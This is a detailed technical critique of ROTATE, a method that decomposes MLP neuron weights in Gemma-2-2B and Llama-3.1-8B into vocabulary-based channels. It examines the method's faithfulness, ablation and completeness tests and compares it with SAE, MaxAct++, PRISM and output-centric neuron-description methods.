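If the token's score on w is average, the first term cannot make its logit extreme. The high score must come almost entirely from u, the part of the channel that w does not contain. A channel could therefore be close to w and help rebuild it, even though its most prominent tokens come from the part that ROTATE added.

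Even if w mixes many concepts, each one should leave some trace in the original ranking. This counts against the possible defence that each concept is too weak to see there. Suppose w is an equal mixture of 50 perpendicular concept directions, so that its cosine with each is about 0.14. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with one of those directions would score about 0.07 on w. If the other token vectors also have length 1 and point in random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The token would then be 3.4 standard deviations above the mean and rank about 90th out of 256,000.

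Under the same assumptions, moving from w toward a token unrelated to the neuron can lower ROTATE's loss. For example, a token may score exactly zero on w but have a logit of 0.8 on a direction whose cosine with w is 0.6. On that direction, the token is 38 standard deviations from the mean, which raises kurtosis from about 0 to about 8.4. With λ = 0.3, the kurtosis term lowers the loss by 0.67 and the cosine distance raises it by 0.4, so the loss is lower than at w.

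The optimiser might not find this direction, because a small turn towards a single token increases the loss at first. But tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a turn towards a group of them raises kurtosis sooner. Such a turn can lower the loss even if w points only slightly towards the group.

Liu and Han also applied ICA to the token embeddings of each model, without using any text or neurons, and found readable components that reflect how the models organise words. Gemma uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its unembedding, so ROTATE searches this same matrix in Gemma. A channel can therefore have a coherent list of tokens just because those tokens have similar vectors, and a readable list is not by itself evidence about the neuron.

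The median rank may also be misleading. About 2.9% of the channels' tokens, or one or two of the 50 in an average channel, were in the original top 200. That is 37 times the rate expected by chance. If these tokens are usually at the top of the channel's list, the channel's main concept could come from the neuron even if the rest of the list is unrelated to it. The lower part of the list could easily be noise, since a concept such as riding may have only a dozen tokens in the vocabulary.

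A median near the middle could also result from a mixture of tokens from both ends of the original ranking. Tokens that w strongly suppresses would have ranks close to 256,000, but they would be as relevant to the neuron as the tokens it promotes. The full distribution of ranks would settle this, especially with the first five tokens of each channel shown separately. The sample is also small, with 20 gate vectors and no in or out vectors.

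A more direct control would be to run ROTATE on random vectors with the same length as the neuron's weights. If these produced channels with equally high kurtosis and equally coherent tokens, those properties would come from the unembedding matrix. Evidence that the channels describe the neuron would then have to come from its behaviour, such as whether it fires on text about a channel's tokens.

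## Tests of ROTATE's directions on neuron inputs and outputs

Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether ROTATE's channels predict when a neuron fires and what its out vector represents. They took 100 random neurons from each of layers 4 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it and layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

ROTATE split the gate vector for the input tests and the out vector for the output test. The tests left out the in vector because the gate's output is mostly positive, which makes the gate simpler to analyse. The input tests can therefore show which text opens a neuron's gate, but not whether the neuron then adds or subtracts its out vector.

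The researchers chose layers whose weights should be interpretable when projected onto the vocabulary. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this projection makes sense even in an early layer. Llama uses two different matrices, so they chose middle-to-late layers, where the residual stream is closest to the form that the unembedding matrix takes as input.

The researchers used 2 million tokens of text from the Pile, a large public collection. At each token, they recorded the residual-stream vector before the MLP layer and the activations of the chosen neurons. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash then described each channel from its top 50 tokens and up to five passages on which the channel was strongly active. ROTATE needs no text to find its directions, but most of the tests evaluate descriptions that depend partly on text.

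### Do the descriptions predict when a neuron fires?

For each description, Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 neutral sentences on unrelated subjects. The researchers ran all 80 through the model containing the neuron and recorded the neuron's highest activation in each. They counted a channel as faithful if the average was significantly higher for the matching sentences in a one-sided t-test (p < 0.05), which compares the gap between two averages with the variation within each set.

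This test is fairly easy to pass. With 40 sentences in each set, a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations is enough. With a gap that small, a random matching sentence would activate the neuron more than a random neutral one only about 60% of the time.

The set-up comes from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which applied a stricter standard by asking whether a neuron activates on all texts that refer to the described concept, and on no others. Even the most confident of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL had high error rates. It would be unfair to demand "no others" of one channel in a polysemantic neuron, because the other channels should activate the neuron too. But it seems reasonable to expect most matching sentences to activate the neuron, which the t-test does not require.

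The table gives the percentage of directions that passed:

| Directions | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 71 | 58 | 46 | 47 |
| SAE features, described as for ROTATE | 49 | 46 | 34 | 37 |
| SAE features, Neuronpedia descriptions | 45 | 41 | 33 | 35 |
| Random | 25 | 20 | 17 | 24 |

If the two sets of sentences differed only by chance, about 5% of descriptions would pass. The random rate is much higher, probably because a polysemantic neuron responds to many topics, so sentences about almost any specific topic sometimes activate it more than bland sentences do. Some of ROTATE's channels must have passed for the same reason. If channels unrelated to the neuron pass at the random rate, about 61% and 48% of the channels in the two Llama layers predict the neuron's firing, compared with 35% and 30% in the two Gemma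 layers. With the same correction, the figure for SAE features described the same way is 17% to 33%.

ROTATE consistently outperforms the SAEs, but most of its channels in Gemma fail. This fits the earlier finding that, in the same two Gemma layers, the top tokens of most channels have unremarkable scores on the gate vectors. Some channels describe the neuron, and others are probably just groups of similar tokens that the search happened to end near.

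### How fair is the comparison with SAEs?

The SAE features came from Gemma Scope and its Llama counterpart, Llama Scope. Avrahamy and colleagues adapted the PISCES procedure and took the 15 features most aligned with each gate vector. In the main text, they describe matching against the encoder's vectors, but in the appendix they refer to the SAE's output matrix, which contains the decoder vectors. A feature's effect on the gate depends on its decoder vector, so the baseline may be weaker than necessary if they used encoder vectors.

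The two sets of SAE descriptions differed by at most five points, so the method of description made little difference for SAE features, but it could still have favoured ROTATE. The describing model saw passages on which a direction was strongly active. Because the cosine term keeps ROTATE's channels near the gate vector, many of their passages will also activate the neuron itself. An SAE feature can be among the 15 closest to the gate vector and still point in quite a different direction, so its passages reveal less about the neuron.

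A useful control would apply the same description procedure to random directions that are as close to the gate vector as ROTATE's channels are. If these did nearly as well, most of the performance would come from the passages rather than from the search for high kurtosis.

The choice of which directions to score probably worked against ROTATE. Its score averages over up to 50 channels per neuron, including those from late rounds, while the SAE score covers only the 15 best-aligned features.

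### Removing a channel from the gate vector

The next test removes a channel v from a gate vector w. If v has length 1, the new vector is

w_ablated = w − (w · v) v

For each neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues took the 1,000 inputs that activated it most and assigned each input to the channel with which it had the largest dot product. They then removed one channel at a time and divided the new activation by the old one. This ratio fell towards 0 when they removed the input's assigned channel and stayed near 1 when they removed a different one. The researchers conclude that each channel controls a separate part of the neuron's behaviour.

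Part of this contrast follows from the way they assigned the inputs. The gate product after ablation is w · x − (w · v)(v · x), so the share of the product that disappears is

(w · v)(v · x) / (w · x)

The top channel is by definition the one with the largest v · x. Unless the channels differ greatly in their cosines with w, removing it will also do the most damage. Some gap between the top channel and the rest would appear with any set of directions.

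A rough calculation suggests how large the gap would be. Suppose a neuron has 50 random directions instead of channels, each with a cosine of 0.3 with w, and activity along every direction is Gaussian with the same spread. The top 1,000 of 2 million tokens would have gate products about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. Removing the top direction would reduce the gate product by about 27% on average, and removing one of the others would reduce it by about 9%. SiLU makes the proportional drop in output slightly larger, since halving a gate product from 2 to 1 lowers the output from 1.76 to 0.73, but the ratio for the top direction would still be far from 0.

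On these assumptions, selection explains why the top channel matters more than the others, but not why removing it silences the neuron almost completely. The assumptions may understate the effect of selection, however, because ROTATE's channels point towards groups of similar token vectors, and the residual stream may well vary more along those directions than along random ones. If it varied three times as much, the top channel would account for about 63% of the gate product by selection alone. Running the same test on channels from a different neuron, adjusted to have the same cosines with w, would show how much of the drop is not due to selection.

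The reconstruction tests left open how close a typical channel lies to the original vector, w. If a channel has a cosine of c with w, the part it shares with w contributes c² to the share of the gate product removed. If typical cosines were 0.9, removing almost any channel would take away about 81% of the gate product. But removing the wrong channel hardly changed the activation, so typical cosines must be much lower than 0.9. This supports reading the published values near 0.9 as cosines for the rebuilt vector.

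The ablation also does not use the descriptions, so it shows that one direction accounts for most of the gate's response to a given input, but not that "riding" or "instructions" is the right name for that direction. To test the descriptions, the researchers could have assigned each input to a channel by its meaning, for instance by asking a language model which description fitted the text, and then removed that channel.

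### Removing a channel from the out vector

A neuron's activation scales its whole out vector, so an input cannot scale one channel of that vector without scaling the others. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore could not match output channels with particular inputs, and instead tested whether removing a channel removes that channel's words from what the out vector represents.

To read the vector, the researchers used a method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), which inserts an internal vector from one run of a model into a second run, with a prompt designed to make the model put the vector's content into words. The prompt was three items that each map to themselves ("cat" to "cat", "135" to "135" and "hello" to "hello"), followed by a question mark. Before the first layer, they replaced the question mark's vector with the neuron's out vector multiplied by a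 constant, α. The model tends to continue the pattern by repeating whatever "word" is in that position.

Multiplying by α is necessary because Gemma's out vectors are short, with lengths of about 0.5 to 2, compared with 100 to 150 for its token embeddings. The researchers tried a range of positive and negative values of α and made the main comparison at 400. At that value, the inserted vectors had lengths of 200 to 800, longer than a normal embedding.

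They sampled 20 continuations from the original out vector and 10 from the ablated one, each up to eight tokens long. They then counted how many of the generated tokens were among the channel's top 50. If f is that fraction, the measure is the relative change

Δ = (f_ablated − f_original) / f_original

Removing a channel reduced the share of that channel's tokens by an average of 87% to 90%, depending on the layer. For one channel of contractions such as "wasn't", the share fell from about 18% to 2%. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised the share by an average of 24% in both Gemma layers and by 14% and 15% in the Llama layers, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points.

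The fall is large and similar in both models, but the arithmetic of ablation makes some fall inevitable. For a token with vector e, removing v changes the out vector's score from e · out to

e · out − (out · v)(v · e)

The tokens that lose most are those with the largest v · e, which are the same 50 tokens the researchers then counted. Beyond this, the experiment shows that the effect persists through the model's own processing and is mostly confined to the removed channel.

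The average also leaves out some channels. Δ is undefined when none of a channel's tokens appear in the original decoded text, because f_original is then zero. This would tend to exclude channels made of tokens that the out vector barely promotes, which are the channels most likely to be artefacts of the unembedding matrix.

Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that the increases occur because a channel's tokens become more prominent when a competing channel is gone. Sampling noise is a simpler explanation. Suppose a channel's tokens happen to make up 8% of one sample and 12% of another. Going from the first to the second is a 50% rise, but the reverse is only a 33% fall, so the average change is a rise of about 8%. Twenty continuations of eight tokens give 160 tokens, and ten give 80. If a channel's tokens are expected to make up 7% of both samples and each token is independent, chance alone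 produces an average rise of about 10%, with a standard deviation of about 60 points. That accounts for the spread and much of the rise, although pooling samples from several values of α would reduce the noise.

The wide spread also weakens the claim that channels are independent, because the average could be near zero even if removing one channel cut another channel's tokens by half in many cases.

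Another weakness of these decoding methods is that a fluent answer may come from the decoding model's general knowledge and not from the vector. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested Patchscopes and another such method on two families of models, and neither did better than a baseline with no access to the internal state it was supposed to describe. This weakness matters less here because the prompt is the same before and after the ablation, so a consistent change in the output must come from the change in the vector.

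A more serious limitation is that the experiment decodes a vector without measuring what the neuron does in ordinary text. A neuron in layer 18 normally adds its out vector, usually scaled by an activation below 10, to a residual stream that already contains the contributions of earlier layers. Patchscopes replaces the whole residual stream with the vector before the first layer, at hundreds of times the vector's natural length. Later layers may use it quite differently under those conditions. A direct test would put the ablated out vector back into the model, run text on which the neuron fires, and check whether the channel's tokens become less likely. The current results support the claim that the channels are separable parts of the out vector, but give little evidence of how much each contributes to the model's predictions.

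### Do the channels cover a neuron's strongest activations?

A set of channels could all be faithful and still miss most of what activates a neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues call the opposite property completeness and tested it for gate vectors. For each neuron, they sampled 100 of the 1,000 inputs that activated it most and found the top channel for each. A judge, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, saw the text with the most activating token marked, along with five descriptions. One described the top channel, and the other four described channels of other neurons. The judge chose the description that best matched the text. These are the percentages of correct choices:

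| Directions | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 55 | 49 | 55 | 60 |
| SAE features, Neuronpedia descriptions | 44 | 41 | 42 | 49 |
| SAE features, described as for ROTATE | 40 | 40 | 36 | 42 |
| Guessing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A judge guessing at random would be right a fifth of the time. If the judge either recognised the description or guessed at random, it recognised the description for between 36% and 50% of a neuron's top activations. On that assumption, the channels account for at most half of these activations, although Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that they cover the majority.

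The test cannot show whether ROTATE separates the channels of a single neuron, because the wrong answers come from other neurons. Suppose a neuron has one channel for horses and another for bicycles, and ROTATE assigns a text about a bicycle race to the horse channel. If the description of that channel mentions riding, the judge will still choose it over four descriptions about software, family members or punctuation. The test would be much harder and more informative if the wrong answers came from other channels of the same neuron.

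A deeper problem is that the researchers choose the top channel by its dot product with x, which encodes much of what the text is about at that point. Among any 50 varied directions that correspond to words, the one closest to x will often relate to the text, even if the directions came from a different neuron. Its description would then beat four random ones, so guessing is too low a baseline. A better baseline would be how often the judge picks the top channel's description when the 50 channels come from an unrelated neuron.

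This problem also affects the SAE features, but less, because there are only 15 per neuron to choose from. Some of ROTATE's lead of 8 to 13 points over the better SAE baseline could come from having more directions. Comparing equal numbers of directions and SAE features would settle this.

### Checking the judge against people

To check whether the language-model judge was a fair substitute for people, the researchers had three graduate students in natural language processing answer 50 of the same five-way questions. They analysed the answers with a procedure from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The procedure leaves out one person at a time and tests whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as the omitted person does. The researchers allowed the model to do worse by up to 0.15, a margin they considered suitable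 for skilled annotators.

The judge scored 0.89 for agreement and the students 0.81. The judge passed the comparison with two of the three students, and the procedure requires at least half. This is reasonable evidence that the judge answers much as a person would, though the sample of 50 questions and three people is small. *AltRA-Test* (2026) reports that about 100 items often suffice for a related procedure that does not need every annotator to label every item.

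Agreement with the students does not resolve the problems with the question, because they saw the same five descriptions with the same easy wrong answers. They could also have matched a description to the subject of the text without learning anything about the neuron.

### Other layers and simpler methods

Avrahamy and colleagues repeated the input tests in more layers, without the SAE baselines. The four layers in bold are those from the main experiments:

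| Model and layer | Faithful channels (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 | 46.9 | 40.7 |
| **Gemma, 4** | 45.7 | 55.7 |
| Gemma, 8 | 45.2 | 43.5 |
| **Gemma, 18** | 46.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma, 24 | 42.9 | 37.4 |
| Llama, 4 | 49.7 | 41.3 |
| Llama, 8 | 49.3 | 35.8 |
| **Llama, 18** | 70.9 | 55.1 |
| **Llama, 22** | 57.5 | 49.3 |

All the scores are above chance, but the four main layers have the highest completeness scores. The other five scores are between 36% and 44%, which overlaps with the SAE scores in the main experiments, so it is unclear whether ROTATE would beat SAEs on completeness in a typical layer.

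The researchers say that the gains are largest in middle-to-late layers, where vocabulary kurtosis is also highest. Faithfulness follows this pattern in Llama, but in Gemma it hardly changes between layers 2 and 18, and layer 24 has the lowest score on both measures.

Two simpler methods that also use the unembedding matrix did much worse. The first, reading down the raw vocabulary projection in blocks of 50 tokens, had a completeness of only 4%, in addition to the low faithfulness mentioned earlier. Guessing would give 20%, so the judge must have systematically avoided the correct description. Perhaps blocks of unrelated tokens led to vague descriptions, and the judge chose more specific ones. If so, completeness scores depend partly on how specific a description sounds.

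The second method, FastICA, scored at chance, with 25% for faithfulness and 18% for completeness. These two failures make it less likely that a list of tokens would pass the tests just because the tokens are related.

### Functions outside the vocabulary

ROTATE searches only for directions that stand out in the vocabulary, so it should miss neurons that serve other functions. Avrahamy and colleagues name two known kinds, neurons that regulate confidence and neurons that track position.

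*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest study of the first kind. It examines entropy neurons, which have unusually long out vectors and change the model's confidence through the final normalisation step. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of them to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions.

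Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with logits of 4 and 2. The first has a probability of about 88%. If an entropy neuron causes the normalisation to halve both logits, its probability falls to about 73%. The first token still ranks first, but the model is less confident.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test while preventing the normalisation from responding. This made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in five families of models, including Llama 2 and an earlier Gemma.

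*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) retrained models to work without normalisation, and its results support this account. In the original GPT-2 Medium, removing the three strongest of these neurons lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the retrained versions, removing the same neurons had almost no effect on the loss.

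ROTATE's output would probably not show that it had missed such a function. Kurtosis ignores the scale of the logits, so the search can sharpen a pattern even in an out vector with tiny logits. ROTATE could then return a list of readable channels for a neuron whose main effect is unrelated to them. None of the published tests covered the final layer of either model, where Stolfo and colleagues studied these neurons.

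The same study describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the model's predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies, which are a sensible fallback when the model is unsure. ROTATE rewards directions that affect only a few tokens, so it can miss functions like this one that act directly on the vocabulary but affect many tokens.

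Some neurons respond to position instead of content. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of open models without gates. They ran encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and code through the models and looked for neurons whose firing depended on a token's position. Some were active only within certain ranges of positions. In the smallest model, ten such neurons in the second layer together covered every position. The out vectors of the strongly positional neurons did not seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens.

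OPT adds an explicit position signal to each token's vector, which makes neurons that depend on position easy to learn. But when the researchers trained a small model without that signal, it also developed neurons that depended strongly on position, though none that switched on and off repeatedly. Models that handle position in other ways could therefore have similar neurons, but how many Gemma and Llama have is unknown.

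Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue from the completeness scores that the vocabulary accounts for a substantial part of what neurons do. The completeness test is poor evidence for this. A neuron might fire at certain positions regardless of what the text says. Its strongest inputs would still have topics, and the channel closest to each input may well describe that topic, so the judge could choose correctly even if the channel played no role in the neuron's firing. The faithfulness test is more likely to detect such a neuron, because sentences about a channel's concept would not activate the neuron more than neutral sentences of similar length. Between 29% and 54% of channels in the main layers failed that test, and some of them may belong to neurons of this kind.

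## Describing a neuron in words from its directions

ROTATE can return up to 150 channels for a single neuron, which is too many to read for every neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues use the channels to explain in detail how one neuron works, and they have a language model merge the channels of other neurons into short descriptions. They compare these descriptions with ones based mainly on text that activates the neurons.

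### One neuron with two functions

The detailed example is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it. Its activation is positive on technical text about negation and polarity, such as C code full of minus signs and comparisons. It is negative on phrases about delay or duration, such as "it wasn't until 1817" and "for many years". Different channels explain the two cases:

| | Positive activation | Negative activation |
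|---|---|---|
| Gate channel | "negative", "Negative" | "until", "Until" |
| In channel | "negative", "positive" | "until", "Until" |
| Effect on the residual stream | adds the out vector | subtracts the out vector |
| Tokens promoted | "negative" and "positive"; closing brackets in code; dashes | "wasn't" and "didn't"; "until" in several languages; "wait" and "waiting" |

Both kinds of text open the gate, and the in vector then sets the sign. The in product is +1.76 for the polarity example and −2.25 for the delay example. A channel for "until" can contribute to a negative product because its most extreme tokens may have very low logits instead of very high ones, in which case text about "until" tends to point away from the channel.

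Avrahamy and colleagues read the output side using skewness, which shows which end of a channel holds the extreme tokens. The out channels for polarity words, closing brackets and dashes have skewness of +4.6, +8.7 and +6.3, so a positive activation promotes their tokens. The channels for contractions, "until" and "wait" have skewness of about −4, so subtracting the out vector promotes their tokens. The input and output sides make sense together. For example, a neuron that promotes "until" in response to "it wasn't" would help to predict the next word.

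The published numbers match this account for the activation's sign, but not for its size. In the polarity example, the gate's output of 2.16 times 1.76 is 3.80, but the reported activation is 2.76. In the delay example, 4.41 times −2.25 is −9.92, but the reported activation is −4.53. The mismatch would remain if the gate values were raw products, taken before the nonlinear function, because that function changes numbers of this size only slightly. Avrahamy and colleagues state the predictions only as "> 0" and "< 0".

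ROTATE found the channels without any text, but choosing the relevant ones required examples of what activates the neuron. The polarity in channel accounts for 93% of the top positive examples, and the "until" gate channel for all of the negative ones. The neuron has other channels, including a gate channel for programming graphical interfaces whose description also passed the faithfulness test. The neuron may therefore have more than the two functions in the table.

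In the Patchscopes test, removing the contractions channel cut its tokens from about 18% to 2% of the decoded text, while removing an unrelated channel left them near 18%. The contractions therefore depend on that one direction, but the test doesn't clearly confirm its sign. The main comparison used a positive multiple of the out vector, which should suppress contractions if the skewness argument is right. The 18% makes more sense if it includes text decoded from negative multiples.

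### Merging channels into descriptions

For their larger comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues took the first 25 gate channels and the first 25 in channels of each neuron. Gemini-2.0-Flash described each channel as in the earlier tests. They then divided the in channels by the sign of their skewness. Gemini used all the gate channels and the positively skewed in channels to describe the neuron's positive activations, and all the gate channels and the negatively skewed in channels to describe its negative activations. The researchers prompted Gemini to use at most 50 words and to give specific patterns instead of vague umbrella terms.

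The researchers chose this procedure after trials on 20 neurons, in which a language model compared descriptions in pairs. For positive activations, descriptions made by splitting the in channels by skewness won 78% of their comparisons, while those made using all the channels won 35%. For negative activations, the figures were 58% and 38%. This supports the idea that the in vector carries information about the sign.

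The merging also loses the pairing of particular gate channels with particular in channels, which was much of what made the account of neuron 9005 convincing. Every gate channel now contributes to both descriptions, so the "until" gate channel would help to describe the neuron's positive activations even though it explains the negative ones. The procedure also does not use the out channels, so the descriptions cover when a neuron fires and with which sign, but not what it writes.

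Some of the descriptions used to write the summaries are probably wrong as well. In layers 18 and 22 of Llama, 29% and 42% of gate channels failed the faithfulness test. If the first 25 channels fail at these rates, about 7 to 11 of the gate descriptions used for each summary do not predict when the neuron fires. The set of first 25 channels also depends partly on chance, because ROTATE often finds the same channels in a different order.

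### Comparisons with activation-based descriptions

Automated descriptions of neurons usually start from text. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 and to score the explanations. A language model uses each explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) points out that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. It also warns that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns.

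*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) applied a more elaborate version to every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method generates several candidate descriptions from text that activates the neuron, then keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. The paper reports that these descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Later papers call the method MaxAct++, and it was one of the two baselines for ROTATE.

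The other baseline, MaxAct+VocabProj, gives Gemini-2.0-Flash the neuron's 20 most activating passages and the top and bottom 50 tokens in the vocabulary projections of its gate vector and its in vector. Its descriptions have the same 50-word limit as ROTATE's. Avrahamy and colleagues chose this version to make the baseline as strong as possible, but in their trials a version with only the passages did better on negative activations, winning 62% of comparisons, while the combined version won 47%.

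The test covered 150 random neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each comparison, Gemini-3-Flash received two descriptions and one passage that activated the neuron, with the activations marked. It chose the description that better explained the activation or declared a tie. The researchers ran every comparison twice, with the descriptions in opposite orders, and counted a win only if the two verdicts agreed. In a check on 50 comparisons, the model's verdicts agreed with those of three graduate students about as well as the students' verdicts agreed with one another.

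The passages came from three sets: each neuron's top 100 activations in the Pile, its activations ranked 100 to 500 in the Pile, and its top 100 in FineWeb, a collection of web text. ROTATE did better than both baselines in nearly every combination of layer and passage set. Its clearest lead over MaxAct++ was at ranks 100 to 500, where it won 63% to 69% of comparisons. ROTATE was almost level with MaxAct+VocabProj on the top 100 Pile activations but clearly ahead on the other two sets.

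Avrahamy and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the methods work. Descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations fit those activations well but can miss weaker ones, while ROTATE splits the weights without regard to activation strength. This explanation is plausible, but the test did not reach far below the strongest activations. In a sample of 2 million tokens, like that in the earlier tests, the 500th strongest activation would still be in the top 0.025%. The results therefore do not show which method best describes a neuron's ordinary activity.

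### Do long lists of themes have an advantage?

A description that lists many themes is more likely to match any given passage. If each theme has a 5% chance of fitting a passage by accident, a description with two themes has about a 10% chance of at least one accidental match, and one with ten themes has about a 40% chance.

The instructions to the judge did not correct for this. The judge was told not to favour a description for being longer, but also that a description should win if at least one of its themes explains the passage, and that extra themes should not be penalised. This rule is reasonable because a polysemantic neuron needs several themes, and usually only one of them applies to any one passage. But it also means that adding a wrong theme does not reduce a description's chance of winning.

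Avrahamy and colleagues published two wins and two losses, which show how this works in practice:

| Neuron | Passage | ROTATE description | Baseline description | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, 6946 | C++ code that gets a host name | sleep, returning, function words, bursting, hanging, code that filters arrays | sleep, pronouns, function words (MaxAct+VocabProj) | ROTATE |
| Layer 12, 496 | "the" in a review of a cruise | "the", plus ten themes such as code overrides, login and female names | proper nouns, inquiry or explanation (MaxAct++) | ROTATE |
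| Layer 22, 1939 | a data request to a media player | data pipelines, archives, payments, alphabets, volume, names containing "ee" | code for controlling media players, "the" and "to" (MaxAct+VocabProj) | baseline |
| Layer 18, 2241 | "poem" in a definition of the prose poem | code, numerical identifiers, syllables, Slavic fragments, coupons | poetic forms, styles or innovation (MaxAct++) | baseline |

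ROTATE seems to have won the first comparison because it listed more themes. Both descriptions centre on sleep, which is unrelated to the passage, but ROTATE's also mentions code that filters arrays, and the passage contains code, though not for that purpose. In the second win, ROTATE correctly identified "the", and its ten other themes didn't prevent the win. In the losses, the judge preferred a short description that closely fitted the passage.

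The descriptions also differ greatly in length. In these four examples, ROTATE's have 50 to 60 words, so some exceed the limit in the prompt. The two from MaxAct++ have seven words each, and the two from MaxAct+VocabProj have about 36. MaxAct+VocabProj is therefore the fairer comparison, and ROTATE's advantage over it disappears on the top Pile activations. ROTATE's lead on weaker activations and on FineWeb is better evidence that the channels add something.

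Two further tests would help distinguish better descriptions from longer ones. The researchers could compare ROTATE descriptions of the wrong neurons with the correct MaxAct++ descriptions. If the judge often chose the wrong neurons' descriptions, the number of themes would explain much of ROTATE's success. They could also show the judge passages on which the neuron does not fire, and count how often each description wrongly predicts that it will. A list of ten loosely related themes would probably do badly on that test.

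### Describing what a neuron promotes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) argues that a description should cover both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. The paper uses "feature" for neurons as well as learned directions. One feature in the paper activates on text about competition in business and promotes the concept of war. Together, its input and output suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

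VocabProj and TokenChange are two proposed ways to describe the output side of a feature. VocabProj gives a language model the top and bottom 50 tokens of the feature's vocabulary projection. TokenChange amplifies the feature while its model runs on 32 random passages, and finds the tokens whose logits change most on average. TokenChange takes more computation than a projection, but it includes effects that pass through later layers.

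The researchers tested these methods on SAE features from three models and on 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five matching sentences and five neutral ones for each description. A description passed if the matching sentences activated the feature more on average than the neutral ones, which is an easier standard than the significance test for ROTATE. For the Llama neurons, 89.8% of descriptions from MaxAct++ passed, compared with 85.6% from a simpler activation-based method, 74% from TokenChange, and 71.2% from VocabProj.

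In the output test, the researchers amplified a feature while the model wrote text, did the same for two other features, and asked a judge which of the three sets of text matched the first feature's description. Output-based descriptions did better than activation-based ones, reversing the earlier ranking. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. But features in MLP layers were difficult for every method, with the best scores only about 45% to 50%, compared with 33% for guessing.

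Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared, by hand, the input and output descriptions of 100 SAE features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and not clearly related for 13. For the other 46, the output description added a different aspect or was more general. If neurons behave similarly, a description of when a neuron fires will often not fully describe what it writes.

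These methods still treat each neuron as one unit and do not distinguish the tokens a feature promotes from those it suppresses. A single description of neuron 9005 would mix polarity words with "until" and "wait", although the neuron promotes them under opposite conditions. ROTATE's out channels could supply that distinction, but the merged descriptions do not use them. The MaxAct+VocabProj baseline doesn't supply it either, because it describes inputs by projecting the gate and in vectors onto the vocabulary.

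### Clustering texts or explanations

Two other methods produce several descriptions per neuron without splitting its weights. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) groups the texts that activate a neuron. It samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% by average activation, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and sorts the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating passages. Sampling from the whole top 1% covers a wider range of activations than taking only the top few hundred.

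In GPT-2 XL, PRISM found several concepts for a neuron that earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic", including quantities, personal experiences and the indefinite article. To test the descriptions, the researchers measured how often a text that matched the description activated the neuron more than a control text did. On this measure, known as AUC, guessing would score 0.5:

| Neurons and descriptions | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Single description from another method |
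|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 (OpenAI's GPT-4 method) |
| GPT-2 XL, PRISM descriptions of other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 | not applicable |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 (output-centric) |

The main comparison is between the best of PRISM's five descriptions and a single description, which gives PRISM an advantage. The second row shows the size of this advantage in GPT-2 XL. When the researchers assigned PRISM's descriptions to the wrong neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, as high as a single GPT-4 description of the right neuron. PRISM's score of 0.85 with the right neurons is well above that, so it finds at least one good description for many of them. For Llama, the average of 0.52 is hardly better than guessing, which suggests that most of the five descriptions do not predict when a neuron fires.

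PRISM may work better on GPT-2, which has no gates, than on gated models. It uses only positive activations, so it would miss half of what neuron 9005 does. Averaging activations over a passage could also hide a gated neuron's response, because positive and negative activations cancel. The number of clusters is fixed, so Kopf and colleagues measure how polysemantic a neuron is by how similar its five descriptions are.

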